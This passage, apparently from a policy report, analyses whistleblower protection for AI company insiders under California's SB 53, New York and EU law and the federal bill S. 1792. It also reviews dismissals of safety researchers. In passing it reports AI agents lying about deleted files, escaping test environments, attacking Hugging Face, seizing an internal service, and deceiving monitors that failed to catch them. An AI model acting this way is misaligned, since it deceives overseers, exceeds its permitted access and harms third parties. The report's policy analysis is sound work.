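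*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California can put SB 53 into practice, concludes that the state still needs to get better at assessing models and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove some or all of these protections.

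### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader than California's rules in the ways most relevant here. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of activities that someone reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a test similar to the one in the federal bills. LawAI says the danger can be to a single person. A contractor in New York who found the transcript could therefore report it without showing a risk of more than 50 deaths. She would still have to explain why a lie about log files put anyone in danger.

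New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 included its own protections for employees and contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reports that under the final version New York will rely on its existing whistleblower statute instead. The act will still require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents, which will give insiders new violations to report.

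On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, also urged AI workers to tell the state about dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct, a more open invitation than the law requires (Gurrieri 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential online portal for these complaints, which at least gives employees a place to report, and advises companies to expect more investigations.

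Ziosi and colleagues write that Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53. New York copied California's transparency rules but left whistleblower protection to a different statute. Illinois may have done the same, so an employee there would need to check both the AI law and the state's general whistleblower law.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group of people than SB 53 does, but mainly when they report breaches of the law. It covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 has no similar protection for relatives, which LawAI thinks could discourage employees in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the Directive's protections were to apply to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive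 can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on her report or when she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. A researcher who told a journalist about a breach of the Act might therefore have a defence in Europe that SB 53 doesn't offer.

The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if no American agency has the expertise to understand their reports. An employee in San Francisco could send a report there, and the Office could ask the company about any model it sells in Europe. But she might not be protected from dismissal. The Directive works through the national laws of EU member states, which would be hard to enforce against an American employer over a job in California. SB 53 might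 not protect her either, because its list of recipients doesn't include foreign regulators.

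## Federal law and the bills before Congress

A federal official who catches an AI model lying about deleted files during a government test can report it under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, but an employee of the company that built the model might have no federal protection for reporting the same behavior. In 2026 Congress considered several bills that would have helped such employees, but it had passed none by the beginning of December. Some of the bills would also have overridden state laws such as California's SB 53, which already protects some of these employees.

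### What federal law protects now

The 1989 Act protects most civilian federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. Congress has never passed a general equivalent for private companies. It has written separate whistleblower rules for industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but none for AI. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who warned a government body that a model might break out of its test environment, as one did before the attack on Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect her.

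Employees of government contractors are a partial exception. Federal contracting law forbids these companies to punish staff who tell Congress, certain officials or a responsible manager about a substantial and specific danger. Frontier developers sell their models to federal agencies, so some of their staff may qualify. But Congress wrote the rule with government work in mind, and a court might refuse to apply it to an unreleased commercial model unrelated to the contract. Newsroom America reported that the House floor schedule for 30 November 2026 listed the Senate's Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, but this doesn't mean that the House passed it.

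Most of the remaining federal protection covers reports of financial misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of the SEC's rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager. The Dodd-Frank Act later added double back pay and the right to sue directly in court. However, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

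Staff therefore gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection when their company lists its shares. Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft have had it for years, and Anthropic's should have gained it when the company went public. It can also cover some people outside the company, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the law protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. Dodd-Frank doesn't depend on a listing, since a private company can also defraud the people who buy its shares. But a listed company has to publish regular reports about its business and its risks, and an employee may know that something in them is false.

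Suppose a publicly traded developer's annual report claims that its monitoring reliably catches models that deceive their overseers. A safety researcher there has a dozen transcripts in which the monitoring failed, and she knows that the executives had seen them before they approved the report. Both Acts probably protect her if she tells the SEC that the company may have misled investors. Neither clearly protects her if she tells another agency only that the model might hurt people, even though the danger is the same.

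An employee can't turn every safety concern into a securities complaint. The company must have made a statement that the evidence contradicts, and the matter must be important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. One disputed transcript would rarely be enough, unless the company expected much of its revenue to come from the model. The SEC would also examine what the company told its investors, and it has no power to decide whether the model is safe to release.

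A separate law, the False Claims Act, covers lies to the government. It lets a person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money the government recovers (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026), and it forbids retaliation. The Act could help an employee whose company used invented test results to sell a model to a federal agency, but not one whose company was honest but careless.

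### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the US Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The short bill would forbid employers from punishing people for certain reports about AI and give those people a way to seek compensation. It would not create a new agency or set safety standards.

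The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone who does business and pays such a person for work. Its definition of AI has five alternatives, one of which includes any system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". Common products with AI built in, such as word processors, are exempt. The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a three-person start-up or a hospital that uses AI to read scans, as well as to OpenAI.

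A covered person can report two kinds of problem. One, an "AI security vulnerability," is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. This definition fits a model's own escape poorly. If a flaw let an agent escape from a test but gave nobody a way to copy the model, an employee who reported it would have to rely on the other category.

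That category, an "AI violation", has two parts. The first is any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. A breach of SB 53, a state law, wouldn't count, but a false safety claim to customers might, since federal law forbids deceptive business practices. The second part, which matters more for misalignment evidence, covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

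Sayidali and colleagues call protection for reports of such dangers the bill's defining feature, but the wording is a little narrower. The violation is the failure to respond to a danger, so an employee who is the first to notice one has no violation of this kind to report yet, because nobody has had a chance to respond. A judge might read the clause generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words that protect a report of the danger itself.

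The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law on federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify. The case arose after the chief of the US Park Police warned that too few officers were on patrol. The effect of a patrol shortage is much easier to estimate than the effect of a deceptive model.

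Under the bill, the person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that she has seen a vulnerability or violation. She can report to the Attorney General or another appropriate official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone else at the company who she reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations. It does not cover reports to journalists or the public. It protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke into a colleague's account to get a transcript could lose her protection.

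Under the bill, an employee whose company punishes her must first complain to the Department of Labor. The procedure and standards of proof come from aviation law, and the standards match SB 53's. If the Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay is not due to her bad faith, she can take the case to federal court and have a jury decide it.

Under the bill, a dismissed employee must complain to the Department before she can sue, and the aviation procedure allows only 90 days for that. Legal 500's description of the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim could therefore mislead her. Most lawsuits must be filed within six years, or within three years of when she learned the relevant facts, if that is sooner. An employee dismissed on 1 March would apparently have to complain by 30 May. If she waited until that day, she couldn't go to court before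 late November.

Under the aviation procedure, the Department can order a company to take an employee back while the case continues. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. A researcher earning $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million for lost pay, before interest. The bill doesn't mention equity, which can be worth more than salary at an AI company. A court could include lost shares in her compensation, but she would have to argue for it, and the company would probably object that nobody can know what the shares would have been worth.

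No contract or company policy could take away an employee's rights under S. 1792, and the company couldn't force her into arbitration or mediation before she sought relief. In this respect the bill is better than SB 53, which doesn't stop companies from sending disputes to private arbitration. A former employee who had signed away her retaliation claims, as OpenAI's old exit papers required, could still use her rights under S. 1792.

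### The transcript under the bill

S. 1792 might not have protected the safety researcher when she first showed her transcript to her manager, because nobody had yet failed to respond to her concern. Her position improved once he dismissed it. If nobody repeats the test and the launch is approaching, she can more easily argue that the company is failing to respond appropriately. Her argument is much weaker if colleagues repeat the test and find a broken tool, but she doesn't believe them.

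She also has to show that she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. Under SB 53 only a very large disaster counts, and in this invented example she put the chance of one at 1 in 5,000. Under the federal bill she can count much smaller harms. She might think that a misaligned model of this kind has a 5% chance of injuring someone in its first year, for instance by concealing a mistake in a hospital's records. Since she is 20% sure that the model is misaligned, the overall chance of injury is 1%, which is 50 times her estimate under SB 53. The launch is only three weeks away, which helps her under *Chambers*, but a judge could still find a 1% chance too speculative.

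The table compares what she and others could do under current federal law and under S. 1792. It leaves out the special rules for government contractors.

| Who reports, and to whom | Current federal law | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher first shows the transcript to her manager | Probably no protection | Uncertain, because nobody has failed to respond yet |
| She tells a member of Congress that the company ignored it | Probably no protection | Protected if her belief is reasonable |
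| A product engineer makes the same report | Probably no protection | Same as for the researcher |
| A freelance tester makes the same report | Probably no protection | Same as for the researcher |
| An employee tells the SEC that the company misled investors about the model | Protected if her belief is reasonable | Also protected |
| Any of them gives the transcript to a journalist | No protection | No protection |

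The engineer and the tester would gain the most, since SB 53 probably doesn't protect either of them for reporting a danger. Outside testing firms would be less clearly protected. A firm such as METR couldn't punish its own employee for a report about a model, but the AI company might be able to end the firm's contract without breaking the law, because it pays the firm and not the employee.

### Gaps and objections

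Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal proposals don't yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet, and that Congress could borrow the missing tools from other whistleblower laws. The SEC can fine a company just for contract wording that discourages reports, but S. 1792 would let a company keep a confidentiality agreement that doesn't mention the right to report. The agreement couldn't defeat an employee's claim, but the employee might not know that. The bill also doesn't offer cash awards, which the SEC pays to some whistleblowers.

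The bill also doesn't name an agency with technical staff to receive reports. The Department of Labor would decide whether the company had punished the researcher illegally, but it has no reason to find out whether the model is deceptive, so she might be protected from dismissal without anyone repeating her test. In aviation, the Department has to notify the Federal Aviation Administration when it receives a retaliation complaint, so the safety regulator learns of the problem. Under S. 1792, it would have to notify only the people named in the complaint, including the employer. Congress could fix this by choosing a technically staffed agency to receive the reports and requiring it to reply.

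Companies could reasonably object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague, as the California Chamber of Commerce did about the danger test in SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the phrase has been part of federal law for decades. That is a fair reply, but experience with the phrase comes mostly from government workplaces, and judges would need some years to work out how it applies to AI. The word "appropriately" may cause more trouble, because the bill offers no standard for judging a company's response. A company that ran two checks and launched the model would say it had responded appropriately.

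Some senators worry about laws that reach every use of AI. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring an emergency shutdown switch in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy answered that another study could delay action further.

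Paul's complaint about breadth applies in part to Grassley's S. 1792, which defines AI very broadly. But Kennedy's bill would have required companies to build something, while Grassley's would make a company liable only if it punished someone for a report. A hospital that never retaliates, for example, would have little to do beyond training its managers. The case for waiting is also weaker for S. 1792, because a study committee would need insiders to tell it what they had seen. Sayidali and colleagues add that in finance Congress acted only after disasters, and that it already has ample evidence of how AI companies can suppress reports.

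The federal approach limits disclosure to government and the company itself, which Bullock and Arnold think protects trade secrets, but a report to Congress could still become public. Congress has 535 voting members, S. 1792 doesn't require any of them to keep a report secret, and the Constitution protects a member who reads one aloud in the chamber. A researcher who cares about secrecy would do better to approach a committee with experience of classified material than a member who wants publicity. The bill could encourage this by requiring agencies to protect trade secrets and by asking Congress to set up its own confidential reporting channel.

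Bullock and Arnold expect such a law to leave out highly speculative harms, which include some of the fears behind the 2024 right-to-warn letter. Human extinction, for example, would be hard to bring under S. 1792 unless the employee could connect it to a particular system. Employees could still express such fears publicly, as many did in 2026, but the bill would not protect their jobs if they did.

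On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Legislators could also object that this accord shows companies are already policing themselves. But the accord is voluntary, and its auditors depend on what employees tell them. An employee who fears dismissal may tell them very little, so the accord would work better with a law like S. 1792.

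### The 2026 proposals and state law

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy. In June 2025, 22 groups urged Cassidy to support it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, quotes them as writing that earlier disclosures by technology workers were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". A year later, Grassley and his co-sponsor Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as Senate amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original bill, S. 1792, already covered contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding that protection.

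In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues praise its whistleblower protections, but with more reservations than they have about Grassley's. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the two members split up the draft because it would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July.

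The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Developers of the largest models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. Saxena's summary of these duties does not mention whistleblowers. The duties would still help insiders if S. 1792 also passed, because a company that hid an incident would be violating federal law, and reporting a violation is simpler than proving a danger.

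Unlike S. 1792, the House proposals raise the problem of preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules on how companies build AI models. The preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress extended it. States could have kept their rules on how people use AI, along with general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

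If Congress overrode all of SB 53 and put nothing in its place for whistleblowers, a safety researcher in San Francisco would no longer have any clear protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. Section 1102.5, California's older whistleblower statute, would probably survive because it applies to every industry, but it protects only reports of violations. A court might also leave SB 53's whistleblower chapter in force, on the grounds that it regulates how companies treat their staff rather than how they build models. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by adding one sentence saying that state whistleblower laws remain in force.

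Companies reasonably argue for preemption on the grounds that a model is the same product in every state and they would prefer one set of rules. That argument supports common testing and reporting duties better than it supports limiting whistleblower protection, because a company that never punishes anyone for a good-faith safety report will comply with almost any state's whistleblower law.

The White House has pressed for preemption too. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous, and to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can’t block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order may lead to lawsuits against laws such as SB 53, but employees keep their rights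 under that law unless a court or Congress removes them.

In September 2026 a group of senators discussed a bill that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

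| Proposal | Protection for whistleblowers | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792, May 2025 | Yes, as described above | None |
| Amendment 6115, June 2026 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | None in the text of S. 1792, on which it is based |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yes, with its own wording | Overrides rules on building models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None in Saxena's summary | Federal rules would replace state frontier safety laws |

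### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Its account doesn't name an objector. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in September, but their summary doesn't name the bills. Paul's recorded objection was to Kennedy's bill, so it isn't evidence that he blocked Grassley's.

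An objection of this kind is little evidence of how a bill would do in an ordinary vote, since a single senator can raise one. Senators from both parties blocked many bills in the last week before the election break, including a well-known one on children's online safety, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass S. 1792.

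The annual defence bill was the most likely way for the whistleblower text to become law before the end of the year. Proposing an amendment doesn't put it in the bill, and negotiators from the two chambers can drop a provision even after one chamber has adopted it. On 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the final version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over restrictions on exports of AI chips to China, which both parties' leaders in the House supported adding. Amendment 6115 had no comparable public push behind it at that stage, so its prospects looked poor, though negotiators sometimes add small provisions that nobody has been discussing.

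Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California could keep any stronger protections it had. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

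This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, including S. 1792 and the FRONTIER Act, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. They can reuse the text, so they mainly lose time. By early November 2026, S. 1792 had been in the Senate for nearly 18 months.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. S. 1792 has a better chance than most AI bills of getting those votes because Republicans and Democrats wrote it together. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write legislation.

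Congressional investigations may start sooner than any of this. Democrats have promised to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January they will have the power to demand documents and testimony. A committee investigating why nobody acted on early warnings at OpenAI would have to question the people who saw them. S. 1792 would protect those witnesses, but current federal law gives a private company's employee no clear right to sue if she loses her job for helping Congress with a safety inquiry.

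Chuck Grassley has already faced such a complaint about Meta. His office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) contains his 22 July letter to the company's leaders, which cites an allegation that Meta dismissed two employees after they gave information to his committee. He invited Meta to tell him if it disagreed. The disclosures concerned children's safety, not AI misalignment, and the letter doesn't prove that Meta dismissed anyone because of them. But an AI researcher called by a committee in January will probably want to know how that dispute ended before she agrees to talk.

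## What happened to those who reported, and whether it worked

An insider who reports a danger may keep her job while the company ignores her warning, or lose it after the company has fixed the problem, so what happened to her and whether her report worked are separate questions. Much more is publicly known about what happened to the insiders, because a dismissed employee can tell her own story, but outsiders rarely learn why a company changed a test or delayed a model.

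### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information, a technology news site. It was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

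He gave his side on a podcast that June, which Transformer summarised in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or research secrets. Colleagues and a few leaders read it, and most said it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and HR gave him a formal warning.

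OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later over a different document, which outlined ideas for future safety measures and which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, according to NDTV. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable and that he had removed anything sensitive. He says the company told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so only his version of that conversation is public.

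His own account also suggests another motive. He was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return in November 2023, and he said a lawyer had asked him whether his team was loyal to the company. Executives may have punished him for the memo, his perceived disloyalty, or both.

The memo apparently led directors to ask questions, since Aschenbrenner heard that the board had "hassled leadership about security". It is unknown whether OpenAI's security improved as a result. Aschenbrenner did well afterwards. According to Fortune (2025), his 165-page paper on the future of AI went viral, and he built a hedge fund on its ideas. An employee with little savings, or a visa that depends on her job, could fare much worse.

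### Later dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

Devin Kim, one of xAI's first engineers, sued over his dismissal in June 2026. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures he proposed for the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His allegations remain unproven, but a lawsuit, unlike an interview, can force a company to hand over internal messages.

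In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had raised concerns about child safety within weeks of her dismissal. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", while the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. These statements come from the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. An advisory council at OpenAI had also asked the company to reconsider adult mode. The dispute was about a product decision and involved no misalignment evidence.

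The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had jobs much more like that of the researcher with the transcript. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

Their dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a *Journal* article, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators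 named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The company fired them a week after checking the phones.

Each researcher says OpenAI gave a different reason. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and she says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

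OpenAI disputes much of this. It told the *Journal* that it had no problem with Wang's access itself and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings. It also said the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, but doesn't say what it was. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to check the accusation.

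Before OpenAI fired them, the researchers had been pressing it on safety. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and Korbak had objected that METR might get too little access. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that Congressman Greg Casar said on the day the news broke that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". He may be right, but the facts also fit the explanation that OpenAI was looking for a leak and found that several outspoken employees had broken its rules.

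### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Under SB 53, the proposed federal bill and California's older whistleblower law, an employee must show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. This means that it helped bring about the decision, even if the company also had other reasons. Her report can therefore be a contributing factor even if she did break a rule.

The remark that Aschenbrenner attributes to OpenAI would be unusually direct evidence that his memo was a contributing factor in his firing. But to win a case, he would also have needed a law that protected the memo. It described weak security, which isn't necessarily illegal, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

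Kim's lawsuit seems to be worded with this problem in mind. It alleges he complained that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording helps him because California's older statute protects reports of violations. xAI could reply that he predicted violations but did not report any.

Beiermeister's case shows why the timing of a dismissal can't by itself prove retaliation. If 200 employees raised serious concerns in a year at a hypothetical company that dismisses 5% of its staff annually for unrelated reasons, about 10 of them would lose their jobs within a year of speaking up, and one or two within eight weeks, even if the company never retaliated. A dismissal soon after a warning is a reason to investigate, but a court would want to know how the company treated other people accused of the same misconduct.

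The *Journal* reports that investigators in the October case questioned other employees too. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' advocacy would look like a more important factor in their dismissal. OpenAI's explanation would be stronger if it had dismissed everyone who did this, regardless of their opinions. The company has those records, but the public may never see them if the dispute ends in a settlement or private arbitration.

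Retaliation can also affect a whole team. Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter: some employees hired to prevent harm spoke out, and the company then dissolved their team in a reorganisation and said its work was everyone's responsibility. An individual employee would struggle to show that such a reorganisation was aimed at her.

Unproven cases can still deter others, because colleagues must decide whether to report long before a court rules. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company. The dismissals did not silence everyone, as more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios the following month, but those sources stayed anonymous.

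A company's lawyers may also learn to say less about why someone was dismissed. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI looked worse after Aschenbrenner repeated the reason it had given him. Vague explanations may reduce a company's legal risk, but they make even a justified dismissal look suspicious to staff. OpenAI could reassure staff without discussing individual cases by stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the researchers' letter asked.

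### Decisions that followed a warning

Crediting a safety decision to an employee's report requires evidence that the decision-makers knew about the report and would probably have acted differently without it. Very few public cases have that evidence.

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements comes closest to a case where reporting worked. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, Vox published the documents, and the company backed down within days. But his refusal needed press coverage to be effective, and it changed what former staff could say but not how OpenAI tested its models.

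Some decisions about models clearly began with something employees noticed in their ordinary work. OpenAI's staff saw the long-horizon model break its limits, and the company suspended access. In July, security responders found agents in control of an internal service, and OpenAI paused its cyber tests for about two days. Nobody is known to have resisted these employees, so the two cases are little evidence of what happens when a manager disagrees.

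Months before the agents escaped, two other OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't doing enough about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* investigation. Executives answered that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that models could launch on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. This is the clearest public case of a warning that went to the right people and changed nothing. It is less clear whether the security measures the two employees wanted would have stopped the agents.

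| Decision | What came before it | Did an employee's report cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its exit terms, 2024 | Kokotajlo's refusal and Vox's reporting | Yes, together with the press |
| OpenAI suspends access to its long-horizon model, 2026 | Staff use under monitoring | Probably, as part of ordinary work |
| OpenAI shuts down the model that attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's discovery and an automated alert | No sign of it |
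| Anthropic searches its old tests | OpenAI's disclosure | No sign of it |
| OpenAI acknowledges the German wiki incident | Publication by outside researchers | No sign of it, though staff had known for weeks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic promise access for outside evaluators | METR's investigation, Jacob Coxon's resignation and press coverage | Unknown |

It is hard to tell what led the companies to make their promises about outside evaluators. Coxon resigned days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Four days after he resigned, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. An insider's protest may have influenced both companies. But Coxon was reacting to an investigation prompted by an outside victim's discovery, and the companies may already have been planning the change.

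The effect of Balesni's proposal on readable reasoning is similarly uncertain. He discussed it with a director and a senior executive in August, but OpenAI still released Astra in September with reasoning that was harder to monitor. In October the company's research leaders said they agreed that the industry needed a common commitment to keep models monitorable. Balesni may have influenced them, but OpenAI's chief scientist had already raised similar concerns in public.

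Insiders have probably had more influence on legislation than on launches. AIWI credits the 2024 right-to-warn episode with influencing SB 53, Grassley's federal bill and a bill in Michigan. It also notes that SB 53 grew out of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which already contained whistleblower provisions. The letter's signatories can take some credit for the attention these protections received, but they did not introduce the idea.

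California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on information the company disclosed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes a public warning by current and former employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. An employee who knew about the incidents could have told investigators which documents to request, and it is possible that one did so.

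By early December, the anonymous warnings that Axios published in November had led to calls for action but no known decision about a model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Casar as saying that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Researchers have measured the effects of reporting much more carefully in corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and used press reports and other records to identify who first exposed each fraud. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Journalists and industry regulators were also important.

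Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This figure is self-reported and omits people who stayed anonymous, who may have escaped punishment.

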